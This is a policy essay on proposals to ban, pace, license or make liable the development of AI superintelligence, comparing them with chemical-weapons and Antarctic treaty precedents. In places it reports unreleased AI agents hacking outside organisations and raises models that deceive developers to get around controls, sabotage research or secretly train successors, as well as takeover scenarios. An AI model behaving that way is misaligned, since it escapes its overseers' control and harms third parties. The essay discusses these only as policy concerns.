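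People who want to ban the end state can cite the two treaties as evidence that a broad prohibition can last for decades and cover weapons its drafters had never heard of. But the broad prohibition did little to restrain a government that was willing to lie, which supports the case for banning precursors. Inspectors need something to count, and the chemical treaty gave them listed substances, declared sites and tonnes. Its members can also update the lists of substances without renegotiating the ban itself.

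The precedent fits AI imperfectly, because both treaties depend on what someone intends to use a substance for. A ban on superintelligence would apply whatever its builder intended. Most of the companies trying to build it say they want to cure diseases and make people richer, so a test of peaceful purpose would do little to separate permitted work from forbidden work. AI legislators could more easily copy the chemical treaty's structure, which backs a broad ban with specific lists that officials can revise.

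### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, has a similar structure. It defines superintelligence in two ways, by how a system performs and by whether it could take over.

The performance test became narrower within three weeks. In the summary Sanders and Casar published on 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system would qualify if its abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if somebody could easily modify it to reach that level. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the introduced text requires a system to beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.

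The earlier wording would very probably have covered the leading systems of late 2026. They write software, translate, summarise case law, answer medical questions and solve difficult mathematical problems at least as well as a typical adult, and it would be hard to argue that this range of tasks is narrow. A system would be covered even if it failed at other tasks. The phrase about easy modification would also cover a model that reached the human level only after its developer connected it to a search engine and a few other tools.

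Requiring a system to exceed humans at most tasks makes the definition harder to meet, but how much harder depends on which humans the court uses for comparison. The average adult can't program or interpret a scan, so a leading model probably already meets the requirement if the comparison is with the average adult. It is much less clear that one outperforms the best specialist in most fields. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as a task, since a lawyer could treat programming as one task or divide it into fifty. An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, defines superintelligence more narrowly. According to the summary on Congress Docket, the definition combines superhuman performance with the ability to operate autonomously over long periods, which would exclude a chatbot that only answers questions.

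The takeover test is closer to what people fear. It covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Current models probably don't meet this test, but officials would struggle to prove that a later one did. Evaluators can't test a takeover directly, so they would have to rely on evidence of lesser abilities such as hacking and deception, and experts would disagree about whether those abilities are enough for a takeover.

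Grabien's transcript of a television interview, *Dem Rep. Casar*, contains a third description of the sponsors' target. Casar defined superintelligence as AI so powerful that it goes beyond people's ability "to control it or turn it off". A system doesn't have to be intelligent to escape control, since even a simple computer worm can spread so far that nobody can recall it. A brilliant system might also shut down whenever its operators asked. If the sponsors mainly object to losing control, a test of cognitive performance is a rough substitute for a test of control.

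The bill also prohibits anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The term covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, hack into computers, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans and modify the system's own functions.

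Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that the bill would outlaw AI already in use, noting that the sponsors themselves had stated in a September press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The objection is hard to answer. Deception may be an even wider category, because almost any language model can write a convincing lie on request, including small ones that nobody thinks are close to superintelligence. Such abilities are also hard to measure. Read literally, the bill would block useful work that a ban on the end state alone would allow. According to Roll Call, Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Developers could pursue those with the best current models only if officials read the bill's list of abilities narrowly enough.

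The bill would also immediately pause development of advanced AI. As Stan reported, the pause would cover systems trained on 10²⁵ operations or more, ten times the cap in MIRI's draft but well below the largest existing runs. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued rules. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and approving weak rules. Afterwards, companies building or selling advanced AI would need a federal charter. They would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public.

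In its first years, the bill would therefore restrict companies mostly through precursors. The permanent ban on superintelligence states the aim, but whether a company has to stop work would depend on the compute threshold and the list of characteristics. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors' summary calls a "corporate death penalty." The criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

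Support for the bill has been narrower than support for the Statement. Several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

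By November Casar was promoting a narrower ban. He posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, and told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against it should be a priority in the next Congress. A day before his post, the evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at certain well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. Casar thought the skinny bill might even win Republican votes. He was one of the broader bill's two sponsors, but he now seems to think that banning a single step could attract more of Congress, whereas supporters of naming the end state usually expect that approach to attract the broadest coalition.

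## The case for pacing, licensing or liability instead of prohibition

Casar's skinny bill would still ban something, but many people who share his fear of superintelligence would rather slow AI companies down or make them get permission before each big step. Others think the law should leave development alone and deal with what companies and their products do.

### The staff letter

At the end of July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which Clark reprinted. They asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and that both companies endorsed the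 letter. By one count, about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3 percent of OpenAI's.

A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, so each keeps going even if all of them would prefer a slower race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this dilemma, and the companies' behaviour that summer fits it. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that after their unreleased models hacked outside organisations, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training, strengthened their safeguards and then largely restarted. Neither adopted a formal pause, though Anthropic said the world would benefit from a verifiable way to slow down together.

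Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was too soft. He welcomed the admission that society might have to buy time but found "may need" evasive. He also doubted that better security or oversight would help once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. thezvi replied that the vagueness was deliberate, because it let people sign even if they disagreed about how bad the danger was and whether it was time to act. The Statement on Superintelligence had attracted signatures in much the same way.

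### Four ways to slow a company down

The letter did not specify the tools. A week later, *How to pace the US frontier* suggested some. It came from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose members include former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group had already called for a verified US-China slowdown that would delay superintelligence to 2040, Axios' *First look* reported, but the new proposals were for the United States alone.

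The simplest option is a temporary pause. Companies would have to use all their computing power for inference, or running finished models, for outside customers. They would keep earning money but have no computing power left for training. The group regards this as a stopgap, partly because companies could stockpile training data for later and their engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run models.

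Another option would let some research continue. A company might have to spend at least 70 percent of its computing power on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Safety research often makes models more capable too, and a regulator would struggle to tell it apart from capabilities research. The AI Futures Project would therefore require companies to publish the results and most of the code from the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its products would pay for all of the work, and its competitors could use the results. Even so, the group assumes that the safety work would advance capabilities about as much as spending another 5 percent of the computing power directly on capabilities.

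Auditors with the same access as employees would check how companies used their chips. A company could cheat by having a customer generate training data and sell it back, so companies would also have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

Instead of these quotas, a rule could let companies use AI in their research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would have little effect if progress were slow, because a nine-month-old model would be nearly as good as a new one. If AI systems were improving themselves quickly, it would hold researchers back a great deal. People who doubt that rapid self-improvement is possible might therefore accept the rule. It would also delay when a model could sabotage research or secretly train its successor to share its goals.

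The group would prefer a limit on risk itself, if the government could run such a system well. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that each company's work would lead to disaster, and a company would have to stay below, for example, 1 percent a month. That is far looser than American aviation rules, which, as the group points out, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Three companies at the 1 percent limit would together reach a 40 percent chance of disaster in about 17 months. The group thinks the limit might still be an improvement, since in its illustrative scenario an unrestrained race carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover.

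A risk limit would reward a company for choosing a safer design, whereas fixed quotas apply equally to careful and careless companies. Fixed quotas also gain most of their extra time early, when models are less dangerous and less useful for safety research. But nobody can measure the chance of a takeover the way an auditor can measure chip use. Companies would press the assessors for lower estimates, and a government could use high estimates to punish a company it disliked. Hernández faced the same choice between a measure officials can check and one that is close to the danger.

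The group wants aggressive pacing to begin by the time AI can do all of a company's software engineering. Its members' median estimates of when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether pacing should start now.

These proposals are closer to prohibition than the word "pacing" suggests. The pause is a moratorium on training, and the nine-month rule partially bans automated AI research. They differ from prohibition mainly in that the AI Futures Project expects superintelligence to arrive and wants to control when it does.

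### Licences and speed limits in Congress

Under a licensing system, a company needs official approval before it can go ahead. OpenAI advocated one for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. The bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Independent organisations would evaluate the models, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the system.

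The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". It could instead limit the inputs to development or require a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think the oversight power would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research, even though the bill itself contains no ban.

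It matters that a licence covers internal use as well as release. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face included an unreleased model. A licence required only for release would come late if the model had already spent months helping to design its successor.

The SAFE draft has its own timing problem. The commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt work, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, companies working at full speed take that long to get from automated software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually everything.

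The United States already has what the Center for American Progress calls a de facto licensing regime. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order stating that it did not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing" of AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended them for several weeks (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request until officials approved a broad release in July.

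The episode shows that a government can hold back a model without a new law, but also that licensing without published rules is dangerous. The administration has kept its framework secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it treats companies equally. The framework also exempts Chinese models with downloadable weights. Schiff's bill would put a similar practice into law, so companies could at least read the requirements. Depending on the standard it set, the licence could be anything from a formality to an effective ban.

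Some prohibitionists support this approach as a first step. The Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence, joined a September letter to the Senate organised with Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signatories asked for binding safety standards and independent audits, which they called the minimum they would expect, and did not mention a ban.

### Regulating uses, harms and firms

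Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, rejects much of this. He has compared banning advanced AI to banning jet engines in 1920, before anyone had built one. Engineers made jets safe by building them and learning from failures, and LeCun expects AI to develop the same way. He would regulate products and leave research alone. He also thinks that language is only a small part of intelligence, and that superintelligence is therefore distant and will not come from today's language models.

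His comparison works better against precursor bans than against a ban on the result. In 1920, a law against jet engines would have harmed nobody, but a law against their precursors might have restricted turbines and heat-resistant metals, which power stations needed. The analogy assumes, however, that people survive the failures they learn from. Investigators can study a crashed aircraft and ground the rest of the fleet, whereas people who want to ban superintelligence think the first serious failure could be the last. The claim that superintelligence is far off has also become harder to rely on, because companies now say they may be close to automating AI research. This makes waiting for a working example riskier, although it does not prove that language models will lead to superintelligence.

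The British government has made a more practical version of the argument. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, which Westminster Brief transcribed, a minister said that existing regulators oversee most AI at the point of use because they understand the risks in their own sectors. A medicines regulator, for example, knows more about whether a diagnostic tool is safe than a new AI agency would. The minister also argued that nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five to twenty years, and that the government's AI Security Institute was already making models safer by testing them with companies' cooperation. Figueiredo reported that when Sobel introduced his bill in September, the government said it was not the "right approach".

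Earlier in the same debate, a peer who wanted binding rules argued that officials cannot regulate, sector by sector, the use of something more intelligent than they are. Nor is any sector's regulator responsible for an AI agent that works only inside the company that built it, improving the next model, because such an agent is not a medical device or a financial product.

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan and the policy writer Dean Ball proposed regulating firms instead of models. A law might apply to any company that spent more than a set amount on AI research and development, and would cover its security, its internal use of AI and how it handles risk across all its projects. A company could not escape the law by training a smaller model or splitting a run in two, and a university or start-up would not come under it by accident. But the law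 would also exempt a small company with an unusually good algorithm. Ball has since joined OpenAI and signed the pacing letter, so he evidently thinks regulating firms is compatible with preparing to slow them down.

American states have moved partway toward this idea. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, places its heaviest duties on companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, but the law sets no minimum standard for its contents.

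SB 53 also requires companies to report critical incidents, but July's events showed that the threshold is high. A guide to the law, which appears alongside LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, concludes that the Hugging Face breach probably did not qualify. An incident generally has to cause injury or death, or materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Requiring harm before an incident must be reported may exclude the clearest warnings. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would do better, since its definition of a critical incident includes loss of control and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

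Lawmakers can also make companies pay for the damage they cause. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators discussed giving AI companies a duty of care, which usually means taking reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under that rule, Hugging Face could presumably have sued OpenAI without showing which precaution OpenAI's engineers had neglected.

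Liability is attractive because officials do not need to know in advance which research is dangerous. Companies know their own systems best and have a reason to avoid expensive accidents. But a company cannot pay out more than it is worth, and nobody can sue after human extinction. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial answer in 2024. He would let courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, to reflect the larger risk. OpenAI might then owe far more than Hugging Face's repair bill. This would make companies take near misses seriously, but it depends on some near misses happening before a catastrophe does.

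### Objections to precursor bans, and the replies

People who favour pacing, licensing or liability most often object that bans on precursors catch harmless work. The London laboratory, for example, would face prosecution for helping hospitals. Bans on research may also conflict with free speech. MIRI replies that its draft leaves existing models and small training runs alone, and that the remaining losses are worth accepting to avoid extinction. This reply is stronger for limits on training than for limits on skills, because few people outside the leading companies need a training run of 10²⁴ operations, while thousands of security firms need software that can find weaknesses in a network.

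Critics also expect a ban to push the work abroad. On 8 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In the Lords, one peer was more worried that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build superintelligence first. The peer argued that it would need far fewer resources than a nuclear weapon and would be easier to hide. That is doubtful while training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, though it could become true if algorithms improved enough.

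China is the more serious case. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn a lot by training on American models' outputs and copying the methods behind them. Scher and colleagues estimate that catching up would take about six months. On either estimate, the United States acting alone could keep its lead through a brief slowdown but not through a long ban.

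Prohibitionists reply that they want a worldwide ban, not just an American one. ControlAI's draft would oblige the government to seek one, and MIRI's draft begins with the United States and China. Supporters in the Lords pointed to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, which governments agreed during the Cold War. That precedent is encouraging, but it was an easy case because manufacturers were developing substitutes for the chemicals, while nobody has a substitute for winning an AI race.

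China would also need a reason to agree. Amodei has proposed a deal that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, alongside tighter controls on China's access to chips. LawAI argues that these aims conflict. With fewer chips, China's best hope of catching up is to find better algorithms, which AI could help it do. If it accepted limits on that research while the chip controls remained, it would be agreeing to stay behind. LawAI would therefore offer China equal access to chips in exchange for a ban on recursive self-improvement. American politicians who want to win the AI race will dislike that bargain, and it would still depend on each country being able to check the other's compliance.

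A related complaint is that a ban rewards cheats, because when honest developers stop, dishonest ones face less competition for a bigger prize. Prohibitionists answer that they would make cheating hard by monitoring chips and protecting whistleblowers. They also deny that there is a prize, since a superintelligence that nobody can control would be as dangerous to the cheat as to everyone else. But that danger deters only leaders who believe in it, and Trump, who thinks whoever wins superintelligence wins, apparently does not. Still, the complaint is not a good reason to prefer pacing, because a company that secretly broke the 70 percent quota or used its newest model for research would gain on honest rivals in the same way.

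The last objection is that a ban may lead to a sudden jump when it ends. Factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep having ideas during the ban, and developers could then use them all at once. The AI Futures Project calls the unused computing power "dry tinder" and worries about it in its own plans for an international slowdown. The biggest training runs already use a hundred times the computing power allowed in MIRI's draft, so a company could scale up a hundredfold on the day that limit ended. If algorithms had also become three times as efficient each year for three years, the effect would be equivalent to a 2,700-fold increase in computing power.

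MIRI's draft tries to prevent the second part of that jump by restricting research on algorithms. The coalition could also raise the training limit in small steps once it was satisfied that AI was safe. Some prohibitionists would add that a permanent ban never has to end. These replies work if governments end the ban on purpose, but not if it collapses. The AI Futures Project suggests "mutually assured compute destruction", which would threaten both sides' chips if the deal broke down. MIRI's draft relies on requiring a departing country to give a year's notice. If the United States or China left, the other members would have that year to remove the chips from a country with nuclear weapons.

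## Does a ban hold once the activity becomes valuable? Antarctica

No government has yet banned a step toward superintelligence, so predictions about how long such a ban would last have to draw on older bans. Few of those are comparable, and the best remembered are the ones that lasted, which did better than the average treaty. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises a 2022 review that they wrote with colleagues. The review covered 224 studies and found that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except those on trade and finance. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed likely to help.

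The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who collects cases of technologies that people delayed or gave up, thinks restraint can also look rarer than it is because people remember failures of arms control better than weapons that were never built. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they started or considered, for example. But Maas concedes that it is often hard to tell whether a government held back because of a rule or because the technology did not seem worth having. The same problem arises in Antarctica, where a ban on mining has been in force since 1998 but mining has never looked profitable.

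### The 1959 treaty

Twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. In 1952 Argentine troops had fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The signatories wanted to prevent a war over territory and keep the Cold War out of Antarctica. Most of their rules apply to steps that could lead to either, such as military bases, weapons tests and new territorial claims.

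Article I of *The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1961) reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and prohibits "any measures of a military nature", including fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests. Soldiers may still go there to support research, because expeditions depend on military transport, according to CSIS's *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*. Whether Article I permits an activity can therefore depend on its purpose.

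Article V is simpler. It prohibits all nuclear explosions, even peaceful ones, and the dumping of radioactive waste. It does not prohibit nuclear power, and the US Navy ran a small reactor at McMurdo Station from 1962 to 1972.

Article IV freezes the territorial dispute. No government gave up its claim or recognised anyone else's, but nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen a claim, and no country may make a new one. Countries can still build stations, but they gain no legal title by doing so, which removed one of the main reasons to race for the best sites.

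Under Article VII, inspectors may go anywhere in Antarctica at any time, a far broader right than diplomats later wrote for stations on the Moon. They may enter every station and fly over any area, and countries must give advance notice of their expeditions. Governments included these rights because of Cold War suspicion, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Australia makes flying inspections*. Only voting members, of which there are now 29, can send inspectors. These are the twelve original signatories and other countries that do substantial research in Antarctica. They decide unanimously, so each has a veto.

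### What inspectors have found

By one count, there have been 386 inspections since the treaty took effect, or about six a year for the whole continent, involving 23 of the 29 voting members. Coverage is patchy. Soyuz, a Russian station, had never been inspected until an Australian team reached it in January 2010, according to the Australian Antarctic Program. In 2020 another Australian team made the first inspection on the ground since 1983 at Molodezhnaya, once the largest Soviet station, according to *Australia conducts Antarctic Treaty inspections*, the program's summary of the team's report.

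US inspections have been irregular too. The one in February 2020 was the country's fifteenth but the first since 2012, according to the security news site HSToday. The next came in January 2026 and covered stations belonging to Australia, China, India and Russia, among others. William Muntean, a former head of Antarctic policy at the State Department, described it as a surprise visit to answer questions about possible security threats (Muntean, 2026, in *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica*).

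Australia's 2020 inspection team found a high level of compliance, and no inspector is publicly known to have found a weapons test or a secret fortification. This is good evidence that the most visible prohibitions have held, since inspectors can go anywhere and a fortification would be hard to hide from them. But inspectors can only report what they find. Each country applies its own laws to its own expeditions, which the editorial *Failing to learn from inspections* (2015) calls self-policing. The treaty has a secretariat in Buenos Aires, but no administrative body oversees its implementation, according to NTI's *Antarctic Treaty*.

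Free access also does not reveal what equipment is for. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, cites reports that four Chinese stations can serve as reference points for BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, and that an antenna at a fifth might pick up signals from Australia and New Zealand. Better navigation helps both research ships and missiles. The United States and Norway also run satellite ground stations in Antarctica. An inspector can examine an antenna but can't see who uses the data back home, so the dispute over these stations may never end. Article V avoids this kind of dispute because it prohibits nuclear explosions whatever their purpose.

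### From mining rules to a mining ban

The 1959 treaty has no rule on mining because its negotiators could not have settled who owned the minerals. Interest in mining grew after the 1973 oil shock. That same year, a scientific drilling ship found traces of natural gas under the Ross Sea. In 1977 the voting members agreed to hold off on exploration and mining while they negotiated rules, and they completed a convention in June 1988.

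It would have been a strict licensing system. A company with a government sponsor could have prospected without permission. To explore an area more thoroughly or mine it, the company would have needed a commission of states to open the area by consensus, and then a permit from a smaller committee. Environmental groups thought that any system for approving mines would eventually approve some. Developing countries, led by Malaysia, complained at the United Nations that a small group of countries was dividing up a continent. Klaus Dodds, a professor of geopolitics, told Daily Maverick (2026), a South African newspaper, that secrecy had made this crisis worse.

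The convention could take effect only if all seven claimants ratified it, and in 1989 Australia and France refused. That January an Argentine supply ship had run aground near an American station and leaked diesel among penguin colonies. Two months later the *Exxon Valdez* spilled far more oil in Alaska. The Australian government's motives were partly financial, since some ministers disliked giving up royalties from land their country claimed.

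On 4 October 1991, just over three years after completing rules for mining, the voting members signed a protocol in Madrid that banned it. The Madrid Protocol made Antarctica a "natural reserve, devoted to peace and science" and took effect in 1998, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2013). Article 7 prohibits "any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research". The ban covers prospecting, which the convention would have allowed without a permit, so it is a precursor ban as well as a ban on mining.

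Governments could change their minds so quickly because Antarctic mining had no workers to lay off or shareholders to compensate. A later rule, on activities that already existed, has taken much longer. In 2005 the voting members adopted an annex that would make the organisers of expeditions and tourist cruises prepare for environmental accidents, insure themselves and pay for the response. Twenty-one years later it is still not in force. On 24 November 2026 Japan's cabinet decided to accept it, but eight more countries, including the United States and China, still have to do so, according to 日本時事新聞's *南極の事故費用、活動の主宰者に負担義務* (2026), a Japanese news report.

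The annex might have stalled for other reasons, such as crowded parliamentary timetables, but the contrast supports banning an activity before anyone depends on it. It is too late to do that for large AI training runs, because a large industry already sells the results. Fully automated AI research is closer to where Antarctic mining was in 1991, since companies still say that people direct their research. That may soon change, given that Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code.

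Acting early also means writing rules for something that hardly exists yet. Article 7 does not define scientific research, perhaps because in 1991 nobody was looking hard for oil under the guise of science.

### What can change in 2048

The mining ban has no expiry date, though news reports sometimes say it expires in 2048. Until 14 January 2048, fifty years after the Protocol took effect, the voting members can change the ban only by unanimous agreement. After that, any one of them can demand a conference to review the Protocol.

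The conference could propose lifting the ban by a majority vote, but the majority would have to include three-quarters of the 26 countries that were voting members in 1991. The change would take effect only after three-quarters of the current voting members had ratified it, including all 26 of the 1991 members. Russia, China, the United States, Britain and Australia are among those 26, so each could block it. The ban would also have to stay until a binding system existed for deciding whether any mining was acceptable and on what terms, so governments would in effect have to negotiate the 1988 convention again.

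The United States had resisted a permanent ban and secured a right to withdraw. If a conference adopts an amendment that has not taken effect within three years, any country may give notice that it is leaving the Protocol, and its departure takes effect two years later. A government that wanted to mine legally this way would have to wait until about 2053 and would first need enough allies to get an amendment adopted. Under MIRI's draft AI agreement, a country could leave on a year's notice without needing other countries' support.

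A similar date passed without trouble in 1991. Since then, any voting member has been able to demand a conference to review the Antarctic Treaty itself, and none has. But the Protocol can't physically stop a drilling ship, so the legal obstacles matter only to a government that wants to stay within the law, or at least appear to.

### Science or prospecting?

A subsidiary of Rosgeo, Russia's state mineral explorer, has surveyed the seabed around Antarctica almost every year since 1998, according to an investigation by Daily Maverick (2026). In recent years it has used the ship *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky*. In a seismic survey, a ship sends pulses of sound into the seabed and records the echoes, which reveal layers of rock far below. Geologists use such surveys to reconstruct the history of the ice sheet, and oil companies use them to find places worth drilling.

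Rosgeo's own words are the best evidence that it is prospecting. At a 2019 meeting in St Petersburg, its staff discussed an expedition to assess the mineral potential of Antarctica and the surrounding seas. Expedition diaries since 2018 contain nearly 20 references to oil, gas or other resources off the one part of the continent that no country claims. In 2020 Rosgeo announced that it had identified about 500 billion barrels of potential oil and gas off East Antarctica. That would be more than a decade of world oil consumption, but Rosgeo did not estimate how much anyone could extract.

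Pavel Lunev, who used to run the subsidiary and now heads Russia's Antarctic programme, says the surveys are ordinary science. James Barnes, an American lawyer who campaigned for the ban, says they violate it (Walters 2023, *‘All’ governments ‘know’ Russia is ‘violating’ iconic Antarctic mining ban*). South Africa, whose ports the ship has used, has mostly accepted the Russian explanation.

The abandoned 1988 convention might have helped to settle this. It defined prospecting as work aimed at finding areas of mineral potential for possible exploration and development, according to Daily Maverick (2023), and treated scientific research separately. Rosgeo's statements look damaging under that definition. But a definition based on aims is easy to evade, because the company could run the same survey again without mentioning oil.

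Openness might be a better test. The Antarctic Treaty requires countries to share scientific results as far as practicable. Polar scientists also run a library of seismic data, asking for the data within four years of a survey and opening it to everyone after eight. Russia's record on openness is poor in other ways. It reported to the 2026 treaty meeting that the *Karpinsky* had carried out seismic work off West Antarctica during the 2024–25 season, but the ship's tracking signal had placed it in the Baltic throughout. Daily Maverick infers that the signal was false, and an Estonian official confirmed an earlier case of faking. But the Estonian Navy told the newspaper that the ship had not left Russian waters since May 2024, which contradicts Russia's report. Inspectors could not have settled the matter by boarding the ship during a survey, because Article VII lets them inspect ships only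 where they load or unload cargo or people in Antarctica.

The International Court of Justice faced a similar question about whaling in the same ocean. An international moratorium on commercial whaling took effect in the 1980s but still allowed permits for scientific research, so Japan issued them, killed thousands of whales and sold the meat. In 2014 the court ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme was not "for purposes of scientific research". The judges considered whether the programme's design suited its stated aims, rather than what Japanese officials intended. The programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales, but Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine whales and did not relate to the programme's objectives.

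Judges could ask the same kind of question about Russian surveys, such as whether the ship's routes make sense for studying the ice sheet. Ordinary disputes under the Antarctic Treaty go to the International Court of Justice only if all the countries involved agree. But if two countries disagree over Article 7 of the Madrid Protocol, which bans mining, and a year of consultation fails, either can take the other to arbitration or the court without further consent. No country is known to have tried this with Russia. None submitted a document about the surveys at the treaty meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026, though Britain had recently published an Antarctic strategy with a chapter on countering mining.

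Governments may have decided that a few survey voyages are not worth a confrontation with a country that can veto everything else. So far the voyages have led to no drilling. But each one adds to what Russia knows about where to drill, and Russia would keep that knowledge if the ban ended, so breakout time gets shorter even while nobody mines. The other governments' silence also makes a broad reading of "scientific research" harder to challenge later, since Russia can point out that they have known about the voyages for decades and done nothing. ControlAI's draft bill may avoid this kind of erosion because it has no general exemption for research, but that also exposes the London laboratory's defensive work to prosecution.

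### Would anyone mine there anyway?

The simplest explanation for the ban's survival is that nobody would mine in Antarctica even if it were legal. Ice covers about 98 percent of the land, to an average depth of roughly two kilometres. Offshore drilling crews would face icebergs and months of darkness, far from any large port. Oil companies have plenty of cheaper places to drill.

This explanation is probably mostly right, but the ban may also have discouraged mining. Governments spent six years negotiating the 1988 convention because they thought mining might one day be profitable. Since 1991, companies have had little reason to develop equipment for Antarctic drilling, so today's lack of interest is partly a result of the ban. The Russian surveys may mean that at least one government still thinks mining there could be valuable, although Rosgeo's subsidiary has also said the surveys are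 meant to increase Russia's presence in the region.

Krill fishing is a useful comparison because it is already profitable. Krill are small crustaceans that whales, seals and penguins eat, and companies turn them into fish feed and food supplements. A separate commission of governments regulates the catch, also by consensus. Its annual meeting in October 2026 ended without new marine reserves or revised fishing rules while pressure grew to expand the harvest, as Heilprin (2026) reported in *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*. Heath (2026), in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*, also counted ten years without a new reserve. An earlier rule had spread the krill catch over several areas to keep ships from emptying any one of them. China and Russia blocked its renewal, and in 2025 the fleet caught so much that the commission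 had to close the season early.

The krill rule and the mining ban had different defaults, so comparing them does not clearly show that Antarctic rules hold only when nobody wants to break them. The krill rule was temporary, so a single veto of its renewal was enough to end it. The mining ban is permanent, and any one veto can block its repeal.

The same rule of unanimity has stopped governments from adding protections at recent treaty meetings. Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* reports that China and Russia opposed special protection for emperor penguins, which an overwhelming majority supported. Members at Hiroshima also failed to agree on admitting Canada, Belarus and Turkey as voting members. At the previous year's meeting in Milan, the United States, which had proposed the original treaty, registered late and contributed little, according to Daily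 Maverick (2025). Hiroshima did have some successes. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) lists two new protected areas and records that members welcomed the American inspection report. Walters' *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released* (2026) reports that the secretariat published the minutes within a month, possibly a record. None of this directly threatens the mining ban, because a deadlocked meeting can't repeal it.

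People drafting an AI ban could copy that default, so that the ban stays until everyone agrees to lift it. Such a ban would be much harder to end lawfully than a moratorium that ends unless everyone renews it, which would have the same weakness as the krill rule. But governments would also find it harder to tighten an outdated limit. That hardly matters for a ban on mining, because mining will still be recognisable in 2048. A limit on training compute needs frequent revision as algorithms improve, which is why MIRI would let a small council change its rules quickly.

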